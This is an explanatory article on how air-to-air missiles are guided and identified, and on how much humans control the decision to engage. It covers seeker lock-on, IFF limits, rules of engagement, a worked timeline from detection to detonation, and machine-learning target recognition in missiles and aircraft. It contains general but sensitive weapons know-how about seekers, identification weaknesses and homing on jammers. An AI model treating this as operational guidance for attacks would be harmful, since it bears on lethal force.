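# Machine learning in air-to-air missiles and human control over the decision to engage

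## How an air-to-air missile is fired and where people decide

An air-to-air missile is a guided weapon that one aircraft fires at another. It has a rocket motor, steering fins, a warhead with a fuze to set it off, and a seeker in the nose. The seeker is the sensor and computer that find and follow the target. A prototype of the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, first flew successfully in September 1953, and the production version entered service in 1956. More than 40 countries use the Sidewinder, according to the US Navy's *AIM-9X Sidewinder Missile* (2021).

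Every missile of this kind steers itself for at least the last part of its flight, and many find their target only after launch, so people have to decide early. The engagement decision, meaning the decision to use a weapon against a particular target, often involves several people before a pilot fires. Software then carries out most of the remaining steps. Disputes about human control over these missiles are largely about what people had decided before launch and what they could still change afterwards.

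### Homing and lock-on

An infrared seeker senses heat. A jet's exhaust gives off strong infrared radiation, and the skin of a fast-moving aircraft gives off a weaker amount. The seeker measures the direction of the heat source, and the missile's computer moves the fins to put the missile on a collision course. This kind of homing is called passive because the seeker sends out no signal. Early Sidewinders had to attack from behind, where the exhaust was in view. According to the US Navy, the L model was the first that could attack from any angle, including head-on. The sun, warm cloud and burning flares also give off infrared radiation, so the seeker must be able to tell the intended target apart from decoys, background and other aircraft, which is called target discrimination.

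A radar seeker detects radio waves reflected off the target and steers the missile toward the source of the reflection. Radar has a longer range than infrared and works through cloud. In the AIM-7 Sparrow, an older American missile, the seeker only received radio waves, so the launching aircraft had to keep its own radar pointed at the target until impact. This restricted the crew, but it also meant that if they changed their minds after launch, they could turn the radar away and leave the missile without guidance.

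The Sparrow's successor, the AIM-120 or AMRAAM, carries its own radar transmitter. The US Air Force declared it operational in September 1991, and 42 countries have bought it, according to *Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for aircraft and their weapons. It is still being produced and developed. The latest version, the AIM-120D3 with new software, was fielded in March 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*.

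When a missile locks on to its target matters more for human control than whether it uses heat or radar. In the classic Sidewinder shot, the seeker locks on before launch. The pilot points the seeker at an aircraft, hears a tone in the headset when it has picked up the heat, and then decides whether to fire. A flare may still draw the missile off later, but at the moment of firing the seeker is tracking the aircraft the pilot pointed it at. A long-range AMRAAM shot uses lock-on after launch, in which the missile leaves before its own radar starts transmitting and first finds the target in flight.

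Some infrared missiles can now do the same. The AIM-9X Block II, a Sidewinder version that appeared in 2011, has a data link, the radio connection that sends a missile updates and orders in flight. According to FlightGlobal, its improved lock-on after launch lets a fighter fire before the infrared seeker has locked on, and so from further away than with the earlier Block I. Export customers got lock-on after launch and use of the data link through a software update, so an air force can change what happens between the pilot's decision and the hit without buying a new missile. The US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) on the missile says the software was released in June 2022 and that 22 countries' existing missiles were to be reprogrammed over several years.

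### Detection and identification

An engagement begins when a sensor detects something in the air. The sensor may be the fighter's own radar, a ground station, or an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that watches a wide area and directs fighters. At this stage, before any missile is fired, people decide where to patrol and where to look, but detection is automatic.

A radar echo shows an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not whose aircraft it is. At short range, a pilot can look at the aircraft to identify it. Beyond visual range, where the aircraft is too far away to recognise by eye, the crew depends on instruments and other people. The US Air Force's doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles, *Counterair Operations* (2019), defines combat identification as describing a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". The doctrine distinguishes three levels.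 The lowest sorts an aircraft as friend, foe or neutral, the next establishes its type, and the highest tries to establish the intent behind its actions. An identification can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another, as when a crew knows the model of a fighter but not who is flying it.

The oldest electronic method of identifying an aircraft is to send it a radio query, which a transponder on board answers automatically. Military versions encrypt both the query and the reply so that an enemy cannot easily imitate a friend. Welsh, writing for a US Air Force base's public affairs office, described the installation of a newer standard, Mode 5, on AWACS aircraft. Program staff expected the upgrade to pick up friendly aircraft earlier and with more confidence. However, the method recognises only aircraft that cooperate, and Mode 5 does not change this. In *Avoiding Fratricide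 of Air and Sea Targets*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) advised the US Congress that such systems really only identify friends.

A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or an expired code, or its own wing may block the antenna. It may belong to an ally that lacks the equipment, which was common when the Office of Technology Assessment wrote on the subject. An airliner answers civil queries but cannot answer the encrypted military one. How much a missing reply proves also depends heavily on who else is in the sky, as a small invented example shows.

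Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer and that no enemy ever answers. A sector with 50 friendly and 50 enemy aircraft would then contain, on average, 2.5 silent friends and 50 silent enemies, so about 5% of the silent aircraft would be friendly. If the sector instead held 98 friendly and 2 enemy aircraft, there would be 4.9 silent friends and 2 silent enemies on average, and about 71% of the silent aircraft would be friendly, even though the transponders work equally well in both cases. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise pointed out that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own or an ally's, and failure to respond will probably not justify firing.

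To recognise an enemy, a crew needs evidence that does not depend on the other aircraft's cooperation, and radar echoes can provide some. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine shift the frequency of the waves they reflect in a pattern characteristic of the engine, which a good radar can detect. However, the pattern identifies the type of engine rather than the aircraft. An American F-16 may have an engine from either of two manufacturers, while the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport share an engine type. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the method should at least separate fighters from transports, though not always military transports from civil ones, and that it works only from suitable angles.

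A second radar method is to resolve the target's shape. A simple radar pulse lasting one microsecond is 300 metres long in space and cannot separate two reflecting surfaces less than about 150 metres apart along the line of sight, so an aircraft appears as a single blob. A five-nanosecond pulse reduces that distance to about 75 centimetres, which is enough to distinguish the nose, the engine intakes and the tail. Software can then compare the pattern of echoes with a catalogue. The catalogue has to cover every aircraft of interest from every angle, because the pattern changes with the viewing direction, and some types resemble each other from particular directions. This comparison is a form of automatic target recognition, in which software assigns a sensor signal to a class of object, and it is one of the places where machine learning can be used. A simpler way to identify a target is by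 its own transmissions, because radios and radars have characteristic frequencies and pulse shapes.

Controllers also identify aircraft by how they fly. Air forces publish corridors, altitudes and times for friendly traffic, and controllers presume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks these rules and nobody has otherwise identified it, they may presume it is hostile. That inference is much less secure, because a damaged friendly aircraft flying home by the shortest route also breaks the rules. Controllers sometimes extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, and so risk misidentifying an unrelated aircraft that happens to be close. Where an aircraft took off can be stronger evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment remarks that few people would dispute that a fighter seen taking off from an enemy airfield is an enemy. But the radar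 has to track the fighter continuously from there. It may lose an aircraft that passes behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft, and when an echo reappears, the operator can no longer be sure that it is the same aircraft.

Fighters, AWACS aircraft, ships and ground stations share their tracks by data link, so the crew about to fire may rely on an identification that someone else made minutes earlier and far away. US Air Force doctrine calls for near-real-time sharing among platforms and warns against making any one of them the only channel for identification data. By 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the American services had agreed that no single measurement would be adequate to identify enemies and that they needed a composite picture. Combining reports makes an identification more reliable when the reports are independent, but only makes it look more reliable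 when several displays repeat the same mistaken report.

### Permission to fire

A pilot who knows that an aircraft is an enemy still needs authority to shoot at it. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when its forces may use force and what identification they need first. They can forbid shots beyond visual range or across a border, for example, and commanders change them as a conflict changes. American forces use radio code words that separate identifying an enemy from having authority to shoot. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the official list of code words from a US inter-service doctrine centre, defines a "bogey" as a contact of unknown identity and a "bandit" as one that meets the theatre's criteria for an enemy. It adds that "bandit" "does not imply direction or authority to engage".

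That authority starts with the commander of the whole force, who can delegate it downward. A commander may first give permission only to commit, which means sending a fighter toward the contact and into a firing position, and withhold permission to engage. The US Air Force notes that where identification is difficult, a ground radar and control centre may be the lowest level with authority to engage. In other circumstances the pilot may hold it, subject to the rules, and unit commanders always keep the right of self-defence. The person who fires the missile may therefore be carrying out someone else's decision to engage. Before launch, anyone in the chain can stop the attack by withholding permission, and the pilot can stop it by not firing.

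Strict rules on when to fire can protect friendly aircraft but also keep a weapon from being used against enemy ones. During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft from the ground, were under a standing order not to engage aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that friendly aircraft repeatedly strayed into the army's defended zones and no battery shot one down, but that Patriot also contributed essentially nothing to the defence against enemy aircraft. The US Air Force warns commanders of a similar problem in the air, where excessive oversight can leave crews waiting for approval when they should act.

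### From launch to detonation

The pilot chooses which radar track to attack. Before an AMRAAM leaves the aircraft, it receives targeting and start-up instructions through an umbilical cable, according to Air Combat Command's US Air Force fact sheet *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022). The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* explains that the fighter's fire-control computer sets the missile's autopilot to fly to a volume of sky near the target, where the seeker should be able to detect it. The missile receives the target's position and direction of movement, but not the identification that people made in choosing it.

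Then the pilot fires. In the ALSSA list, "abort" means ending an attack before weapons release, or ending a mission. The definition does not cover a missile already in flight.

In a long-range shot, the missile first steers by inertial guidance. It measures its own accelerations and turns, uses them to calculate its position, and heads for the point where it should meet the target. Because the target keeps moving, the launching aircraft continues to track it and sends corrections over the data link. Computers at both ends handle the corrections, while the crew decides whether to keep the target within their radar's view to help guide the missile or turn away for their own safety.

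It is less clear whether the crew can call off the shot after launch. NAVAIR describes a link that sends the missile updated target information, but neither NAVAIR nor Air Combat Command mentions a command to break off or self-destruct. The same link could technically carry such a command, and some versions of some missiles may accept one. A Sparrow had nothing to home on without its aircraft's radar, but an AMRAAM that stops receiving updates can fly on toward the last predicted meeting point and search there with its own radar, relying on older information. A crew that turns away after firing may therefore make the missile less likely to hit anything, but this does not cancel the shot.

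Once the target comes within range of the missile's own radar, the seeker switches on and the missile guides itself without a further human order. At shorter distances, the AMRAAM can use its own radar without depending on the aircraft. If the target jams that radar with noise, the missile can steer toward the source of the jamming. NAVAIR presents this independence as an advantage for the pilot, who can fire several missiles at several targets and take evasive action while they fly.

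During the final approach, the seeker measures the target's direction many times a second and the fins respond. BAE Systems, which makes seekers and guided weapons and so has an interest in selling autonomy, argues that human judgment and communication cannot keep up with this phase because it lasts only seconds. This is hard to dispute for steering, since no one could fly the missile by hand through the last turn. The argument is weaker for stopping the attack, because a person who cannot steer in the last ten seconds might still be able to send a single command to abort. BAE Systems also stresses that operators choose the targets beforehand. The US Defense Department relies on this feature to class such weapons as at most semi-autonomous.

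In the last step, a small radar in the AMRAAM's fuze senses that the target is close and sets off the warhead, which throws out fragments, so the missile does not have to hit the aircraft. No person takes part in this step or can undo it.

### Forty-six seconds

Real ranges and speeds are secret, so this example uses invented round numbers to show the proportions. Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other at 0.3 km/s each, and one detects the other at 150 km. They close at 0.6 km/s, so they take 150 seconds to cover the 90 km to a firing distance of 60 km. The pilot then launches a missile that averages 1.0 km/s. The missile and target close at 1.3 km/s, so the flight lasts about 46 seconds (60 ÷ 1.3). If the seeker switches on 15 km from the target, that happens about 35 seconds after launch, about 12 seconds (15 ÷ 1.3) before the missile reaches the target.

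| Time from launch | Distance to target | Event | Who or what acts | Can people still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −150 s | 150 km | Detection; identification and authorisation follow | Sensors, then crew, controllers and commanders | Yes |
| 0 s | 60 km | Launch | Pilot | Until the missile leaves |
| 0 to 35 s | 60 to 15 km | Flight on data-link updates | Computers on aircraft and missile; crew keeps tracking or turns away | Only if the missile accepts a recall order |
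| 35 s | 15 km | Seeker switches on | Missile's computer | As above, if the link still works |
| 46 s | Close to zero | Detonation | Fuze | No |

On these figures, the engagement lasts 196 seconds from first detection. If launch is the last human act, a little under a quarter of that time comes after it. If instead, with the same flight, the crew watches the target and could send a recall order until the seeker switches on, only the last 12 seconds, about 6% of the engagement, are outside their control.

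This arithmetic is rough because a real missile slows down after its motor burns out, and a real target turns. If the target in this example reversed course at launch, the closing speed would fall to 0.7 km/s and the flight would take about 86 seconds, provided the missile had enough energy. A launch at 120 km would also lengthen the flight, to 92 seconds at the original closing speed. The seeker would still switch on with about 12 seconds left, so all of the added time would fall in the middle stretch, when a person with a working link and a recall command would have the best chance to intervene.

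During the 46 seconds of a long-range shot, an aircraft flying at 0.3 km/s covers about 14 km. That is enough to leave the place where the crew last identified it, or to bring another aircraft into the area that the seeker will search. A short-range infrared missile fired from 5 km at a closing speed of 1 km/s arrives in five seconds, so the pilot has no realistic chance to reconsider. But its seeker was already following the aircraft that the pilot had picked out, perhaps by eye, when the missile left the rail. The long-range shot gives the pilot nine times as long to reconsider, but the missile's own seeker may have no target in view for three-quarters of that time.

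## What seeker software does and where machine learning enters

When the seeker of a long-range missile switches on, its software has only seconds to find an aircraft that the crew may have chosen a minute earlier. The software searches the acquisition basket, the volume of sky in which the seeker can detect a target at that moment, and the missile pursues whatever the software selects. The missile carries out the crew's decision only if the software selects the aircraft they chose. Engineers have traditionally written this software by hand. Researchers in the United States and China are working on building it with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. It is not publicly known whether any air-to-air missile in service already recognises targets this way.

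### Finding, following and choosing

The software first has to detect that something is there. Every sensor produces noise, meaning random variation in its readings, so the software compares each reading with a threshold and treats anything above it as a possible target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker checks 1,000 patches of sky 50 times a second, for a total of 50,000 checks a second. If noise alone exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 checks, the software gets five false detections every second. Raising the threshold until noise exceeds it only once in 10 million checks cuts this to one every 200 seconds, but the faint signal of a distant aircraft may also fall below the higher threshold.

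A single detection gives the object's direction at one instant, but the missile needs a continuous track to steer by. The software predicts where the object should appear a moment later, searches near that point, and uses the detection it finds there to correct the prediction. This works well while the object is alone. When two aircraft cross, both may appear near the predicted point, and the software can continue the track with the wrong one. The track still looks smooth, so the software can't detect the switch from the track alone.

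The software also has to separate the target from the background, decoys and other aircraft. Better software for rejecting sunlit clouds and flares raises little dispute about human control, because nobody wants a missile to chase them. Other aircraft are harder, because one in the seeker's search area may match the intended target in everything the sensor can measure, even though the crew did not choose it and had no permission to attack it.

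If several candidates remain, the software has to pick one. *Air Force reaches out to industry for machine autonomy and advanced sensors*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, summarises a US Air Force research request. The jobs it lists for future weapon radars include "target selection", "non-target rejection", tracking in the final approach and choosing the point on the target to hit. Engineers use "target selection" here to mean picking one signal out of several. US policy uses almost the same words for choosing whom to attack, and part of the dispute over these missiles is whether picking a signal can amount to making that choice.

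In an invented example, a seeker detects two aircraft. The software scores each from 0 to 1 for how close it is to the position sent by the launching aircraft, and again for how much it looks like a fighter. Aircraft A scores 0.8 for position and 0.6 for appearance, while B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the two scores count equally, the software chooses A, by 0.70 to 0.60. If appearance counts for four-fifths of the total, it chooses B, by 0.78 to 0.64. Whoever sets that weighting, perhaps years before the shot, decides how far the seeker's own measurements can override the crew's information.

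### From a hot spot to a picture

The first Sidewinders relied mostly on the pilot to distinguish the target from other heat sources. The seeker had a single heat detector behind a spinning patterned disc, which turned the direction of a heat source into an electrical signal without forming a picture. The missile steered toward the dominant heat source in its narrow view, so the pilot had to line up the shot with clear sky behind the enemy's exhaust.

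Imaging seekers have a grid of detectors that produces a heat picture many times a second. The AIM-9X, the current Sidewinder, has an imaging seeker, and so do the European short-range missiles ASRAAM and IRIS-T. The AIM-9X began entering service in the early 2000s (Trevithick, 2026, *Unique AIM-9X Sidewinders Now Seen On USAF F-35As In The Middle East*). Software can use the heat pictures to measure an object's outline, compare it with the outline a moment earlier, and reject an object whose shape or motion does not fit an aircraft. Radar seekers changed similarly when better processing let them separate echoes by speed and distance instead of simply following the strongest.

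Images help least at long range, where an aircraft fills only a pixel or two. Its shape becomes visible as the missile gets closer. An infrared missile launched before lock-on may therefore have to choose its target while every candidate is still only a pixel or two, relying on position and motion.

An imaging seeker does not have to use machine learning. Programmers could write rules about outlines and movement long before deep learning overtook other image-recognition methods in the early 2010s. Deep learning uses large networks of simple calculating units.

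### Written rules and trained recognisers

Automatic target recognition software may distinguish aircraft from everything else, fighters from transports, or one model of fighter from another. None of these distinctions establishes whose aircraft it is. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly the Su-27.

An engineer writing rules by hand might classify an object as an aircraft if it is longer than 8 metres and moves faster than 100 metres a second (these numbers are invented). A reviewer could work out from such a rule, before any missile flew, that the software would reject a three-metre drone and accept an airliner.

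To build a learned recogniser, engineers instead collect many sensor recordings, label each with the right answer, and let a program adjust a large set of numbers inside the recogniser until its outputs match the labels. The finished software contains no written rule about length or speed. To find out how it classifies airliners, a reviewer has to run it on recordings of airliners, from many angles and in many conditions, and count the errors.

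In practice, the difference between handwritten and learned software is less clear. Long sets of handwritten rules interact in ways that their programmers fail to predict, and engineers tune handwritten thresholds on recorded data. Some systems use both methods. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems* describes software that merges results from two recognisers, one based on models of the target and the other on machine learning. The use of learning also varies with the sensor. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, treats machine learning as already commonplace for recognising objects and faces in images. In *Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems*, the agency set out to develop the foundations for applying machine learning to radio signals, where engineers had designed radar and communications systems by conventional means.

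### What training changes for oversight

A learned recogniser needs examples of enemy aircraft, which are scarce because an air force cannot arrange to record an opponent's new fighter from every angle. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), from the Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate, which develops technology for air-launched weapons, describes the usual substitute. Engineers use a computer model of the target to calculate how it would appear to the sensor, then train the recogniser on the results. The computer model may be inaccurate or unavailable, and someone has to check the calculated signals against real ones. A recogniser trained this way performs worse on real sensor data, a mismatch that Gray calls "a significant problem for DoD", the Department of Defense. An official who approves a weapon based on simulated tests may therefore expect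 it to be more reliable than it will be in use.

Errors are also harder to foresee. Suppose every fighter in a set of training images appears against clear sky and every airliner against cloud. The program can match all the labels by learning to recognise cloud, and it will then label an airliner in clear sky as a fighter. Tests drawn from the same set of images would not expose the fault. A related problem arises when the training examples leave out a type of aircraft, because a simple recogniser has to assign it to one of the classes it has. Engineers can reduce this problem by adding an "unknown" class or setting a minimum confidence for accepting an answer, but a recogniser can still report high confidence in a wrong answer.

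A software update can change what the weapon attacks. If the software uses written rules, reviewers can compare the old text with the new. Retraining a recogniser can change thousands or millions of internal numbers at once, so one that has learned a new type of aircraft may have become worse at recognising an old one, and testers have to repeat the earlier tests to find out. The missile looks the same after an update, and the pilot follows the same steps to fire it. Air forces already use software updates to change the behaviour of missiles they own, as with the AIM-9X release for 22 countries, although nothing published about that release suggests that it involved machine learning.

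Developers can freeze a trained recogniser before the missile enters service, so that the same input produces the same output on the test range and in combat. A recogniser that kept adapting in use would be much harder to oversee, since nobody could have tested the exact version that guides the shot. The Air Force Research Laboratory has shown interest in such adaptation. *Autonomous Target Recognition*, a list of research interests at the laboratory's Munitions Directorate, includes "Real-time/on-line training or adaptation". The list comes from the Doolittle Institute, which connects the directorate with outside researchers.

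### Missiles in service

There appears to be no public confirmation that any air-to-air missile in service recognises its targets with learned software. That is weak evidence that none does, because a government that had fielded such software would have good reason to keep it secret. An enemy who knew how a seeker worked could look for ways to evade it. Official fact sheets on the AMRAAM describe its guidance in general terms and omit how engineers built its recognition software. The newest version received new software in 2024, but the published descriptions do not include the methods used to build it.

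Companies like to advertise artificial intelligence, so their silence about it in a particular missile is weak evidence that the missile doesn't use it. But their advertising is also hard to interpret, because "AI" has long covered handwritten decision rules as well as machine learning. Lockheed Martin (2025) writes of the PAC-3, an interceptor that Patriot batteries fire from the ground, that "every PAC-3 ever fielded has featured an embedded AI software component". If this referred to machine learning, it would be the clearest statement about any fielded missile of a related kind. The company does not say that the component learned from data, though, and the same article mentions machine learning as something the company is investing in to improve the missile. The statement leaves open whether even this surface-to-air weapon uses a trained recogniser.

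### Research on missile seekers

There is much better evidence that the US Air Force wants machine learning in seekers than that it already has it there. The Doolittle Institute's list covers work from basic image processing to flight tests of seeker software, and includes deep learning and machine learning among the approaches of interest. The phrase "AI/ML and/or traditional algorithms" appears repeatedly in its requests, so the laboratory has not committed itself to machine learning. The list covers guided weapons in general, many of which attack targets on the ground. Gray's example of how surroundings can help recognition is also a ground target, a tank, which is more likely to be in some parts of a landscape than in others. An empty sky provides fewer clues of this kind.

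A separate request, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Dominance* (2025), specifically concerns air combat. It invites proposals for contracts together worth up to $750 million, and describes seeker science, artificial intelligence and weapon algorithms as part of the Munitions Directorate's work. Only a little of that money may go to machine learning, since the research areas also include rocket motors, warheads, batteries and launch racks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks industry to develop enabling technologies in missile electronics* (2025) reports that the Air Force also wants data links to support swarms of air-to-air missiles.

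Some of this research would apply machine learning to steering. The Doolittle Institute's *Missile Guidance and Control Technologies* lists reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, and "simultaneous learning and control". A missile that had learned to turn more efficiently might follow a less predictable path, but it would still chase the target it already had. Learned recognition directly affects which aircraft the missile attacks, and a policy that treated all machine learning in missiles alike would not account for this difference.

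Learned recognition could also tie a missile more closely to the crew's decision. An AMRAAM does not carry the identification that led the crew to choose its target. The Munitions Directorate is looking for compact ways to represent a target's appearance and automatic ways to pass information from the aircraft's sensors to the seeker, so that the seeker can better find "the target selected by" the aircraft's system. A missile with that information might reject a neighbouring aircraft that today's seeker would accept. The same list also includes "reduced operator burden, and/or greater system autonomy", so the technology could equally take work away from the crew.

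Another proposal is for several missiles to share what their seekers detect. Gray expects that combining their data would probably improve confidence in the identification. That is more likely if the missiles have different kinds of sensors or view the object from different angles, but missiles that carry the same trained recogniser could all make the same mistake.

Chinese researchers have laboratory results for target-recognition software meant for air-to-air missiles. In August 2026, TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reported on a model that recognises the heat patterns of the two American stealth fighters and, according to its developers, is small enough for the limited computers on missiles. It was right more than 90% of the time in laboratory tests, but the targets were simulated. An Jiangshan, the study's first author, said such software "could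 become widely used in future air-to-air missiles". The headline's "missile system" is misleading, because the article describes only a recognition model, which nobody has shown to work on real aircraft in flight.

Coverage of an earlier Chinese project on infrared sensing has a similar gap between headline and content. South China Morning Post's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope* (2025) reports that the researchers stressed their system was for improving fire control, meaning the aiming and direction of weapons, and not for fully autonomous strikes. They used the characteristics of an existing Chinese infrared sensor to support the approach. Both projects are tested research, and neither shows what Chinese missiles in service contain.

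### Software in the launching aircraft

Machine learning for target recognition is better documented in aircraft than in missiles. An aircraft's recognition software runs before launch, and its output goes to a crew who can question it, ask someone else or hold fire, whereas a missile's output goes straight into guidance. Gray's comparison also suggests that aircraft are the easier place to start. A missile is expendable, with cheap sensors and a limited processor, and has seconds to minutes to find its target. An aircraft's fire-control system has far better sensors, more computing power and minutes or longer to find the target.

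DARPA's TRACE programme, now complete, aimed to help aircraft radar recognise targets on the ground. DARPA said that pilots attacking movable targets had to fly dangerously close to confirm them by eye, and that both people and machines raised too many false alarms when they worked from radar images at a distance. In July 2015 the Air Force awarded a $6 million contract for the programme to a small company, Deep Learning Analytics, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015). Nine months into the 40-month contract, the company had built a deep-learning prototype to help pilots find targets, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* (2016). The United States has therefore funded learned recognition for airborne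 targeting for more than a decade. However, TRACE was not a missile seeker, and recognising a vehicle among trees and buildings is a different problem from recognising an aircraft in the sky.

Lockheed Martin has since demonstrated software that classifies ships in radar images, with tools for retraining it rapidly, according to ASDNews' *LM Revolutionizes Maritime Surveillance with AI-Powered Tech* (2025). The company's test most relevant to air combat was on an F-35 fighter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lockheed Martin (2026) says a machine-learning model resolved doubts about which radio or radar transmitter the aircraft was picking up and showed its identification on the pilot's display. The company calls this the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight. Engineers on the ground then labelled new transmitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version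 for the next flight.

The company paid for the project itself, without a specific Air Force contract, and released few details of how the model works, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). Lockheed's announcement gives no error rate. Under the Air Force's existing system, Breaking Defense reports, a specialist wing in Florida analyses unfamiliar signals and sends updated data files to aircraft around the world. This can take months for older aircraft, but only hours for a growing number of newer systems. Retraining within minutes would be valuable against an enemy who keeps changing signals, but it would leave testers very little time before the next flight to check that the new version still identified everything the old one did.

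A mistake by such software could send even a missile without machine learning after the wrong aircraft, because nothing in the missile can correct a false label on the pilot's display. Machine learning in the aircraft therefore matters to the decision to engage, although it acts while people can still intervene. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the company has also tested AI that flew a fighter through 27 intercepts using a live sensor, but this software was also in the aircraft rather than the missile.

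### Missiles under development

The newest American missiles are the most likely to use learned recognition and among the least open to inspection. The AIM-260A, which is to replace the AMRAAM in US service, remains highly classified, according to Asia Times. Shephard's *Sophistication versus simplification*, a defence trade article from October 2026, still gave few details about it. The AIM-424 "Malice", a very long-range missile, became public only in August 2026. *AIM-424 "Malice" Very Long-Range Air-To-Air Missile Emerges From The Shadows* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the US Navy intends it for the Super Hornet, the F-35C and the planned F/A-XX fighter. *Tiny Air-To-Air Missile In Development For Stealthy U.S. Navy Combat Aircraft* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Navy is also developing a very small missile for its stealthy combat aircraft.

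A longer-range missile depends more on its seeker's software, whether or not that software uses machine learning, because more can change in the sky before the seeker switches on. A small missile has less room for sensors and computers, which limits the recognition software it can run, although processors keep shrinking.

The word "intelligent" is just as vague outside the United States. *Review of Foreign Air-to-Air Missiles Development in 2025* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026), written at an engineering institute in Shanghai, covers missiles including Russia's R-77M and R-37M and Europe's Meteor. It finds that military powers are emphasising longer range, networking and "intelligent combat capabilities". A missile that shares data over a network might reasonably count as intelligent in this sense even if none of its components were trained with machine learning. How Meteor's software picks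 out its target is not public either.

With so little official information, outside observers rely on what they can see. In November 2026, Trevithick noticed that American F-35As in the Middle East were carrying AIM-9Xs in a new white or light grey finish, and suggested that this could indicate a new version, perhaps with a coating that reflects less radar. Photographs would not show whether a missile's recogniser had been retrained.

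## The view that the person who launches has made the decision

Current US policy on radar-guided air-to-air missiles rests on the view that a pilot who fires one at an aircraft 60 km away has already decided whom to attack. On this view, the missile carries out the pilot's decision, and its software is a means of hitting the chosen aircraft, whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it on examples. People who hold this view accept that the missile steers itself and may find its target only in flight, but they deny that finding an aircraft someone else has chosen amounts to deciding to attack it.

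### The case for it

Before firing, people must determine whether the aircraft is hostile, whether the rules of engagement allow a shot, and who else might be at risk. An AMRAAM receives only the target's position and direction of movement, so its software lacks the evidence to reassess whether the aircraft is hostile.

People already think this way about simpler weapons. An artillery shell can take a minute to land, and it will hit whoever has moved to the point of impact in the meantime. People still say that the gun crew and the officer who ordered the fire made the decision, and that they accepted the risk that something would change. A homing missile follows its target as it moves, so it should match the shooter's intention more often than a shell does. The comparison fails when a second aircraft appears, because the missile's seeker can switch to it, which a shell can't do.

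Air forces have also worked with homing missiles for a long time. The AMRAAM had been operational for 21 years when the Department of Defense issued the first US policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). That record shows that crews can plan around a missile that finds its target in flight, and that many governments accept one. It is weaker evidence about where the decision lies, since officials writing a definition in 2012 had good reason to choose one that fitted the weapons they already owned. Much of the experience also predates deep learning, so it gives little indication of how crews would cope with a recogniser whose errors are harder to foresee.

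The argument most relevant to machine learning is that better target discrimination makes the missile more likely to follow the pilot's choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews fire 100 long-range shots, and that in 10 of them a second aircraft has strayed into the acquisition basket. A seeker that cannot tell the two aircraft apart will pick the wrong one about half the time, so about five missiles will chase an aircraft that nobody chose. With a seeker that errs in only one such case in ten, the expected number falls to one, although the crews' decisions are the same. On these figures, rejecting the better software to preserve human control would send four more missiles, on average, after aircraft that nobody chose.

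This works only if "better" means better at finding the aircraft the crew selected. A recogniser trained to spot fighters can improve at that task and still get worse at following the crew's choice, if it switches from their target to a nearby aircraft that looks more like a fighter. Counting how often the software recognises a fighter would not reveal the problem. Testers would have to put two fighters in the basket and count how often the missile pursues the one the crew selected. The US Air Force's research on passing a target's appearance from the aircraft's sensors to the seeker fits this view well, because it would give the missile more of the information the crew had.

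Supporters can also argue that a stricter rule would make crews less safe. An AMRAAM crew can turn away early, while a Sparrow crew had to stay but could still end the attack. Whether the added safety justifies giving up that control depends partly on how often crews learn something in the last half minute that would have changed their minds. If they almost never do, turning away early takes very little from their judgment. Only records of real shots could show how often this happens.

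### Who holds it

The US Defense Department has done the most to turn this view into rules, and American diplomats defend a broader version of it at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US delegation rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Americans argue that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling combatants from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military gain, and taking precautions. They add that a fixed standard of control would hold back their forces against opponents who ignore it, and that commanders and operators stay accountable in any case. If nobody can recall a missile after launch, people have to make all of these judgments before they fire it.

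Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that revised the policy in 2023. During the revision, he said that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound", as quoted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He was defending the whole framework, which covers far more than air-to-air missiles. Among manufacturers, BAE Systems comes closest to stating the view outright when it stresses that operators choose a guided weapon's targets beforehand. BAE has a commercial interest in saying so, but it describes the usual sequence of a shot correctly.

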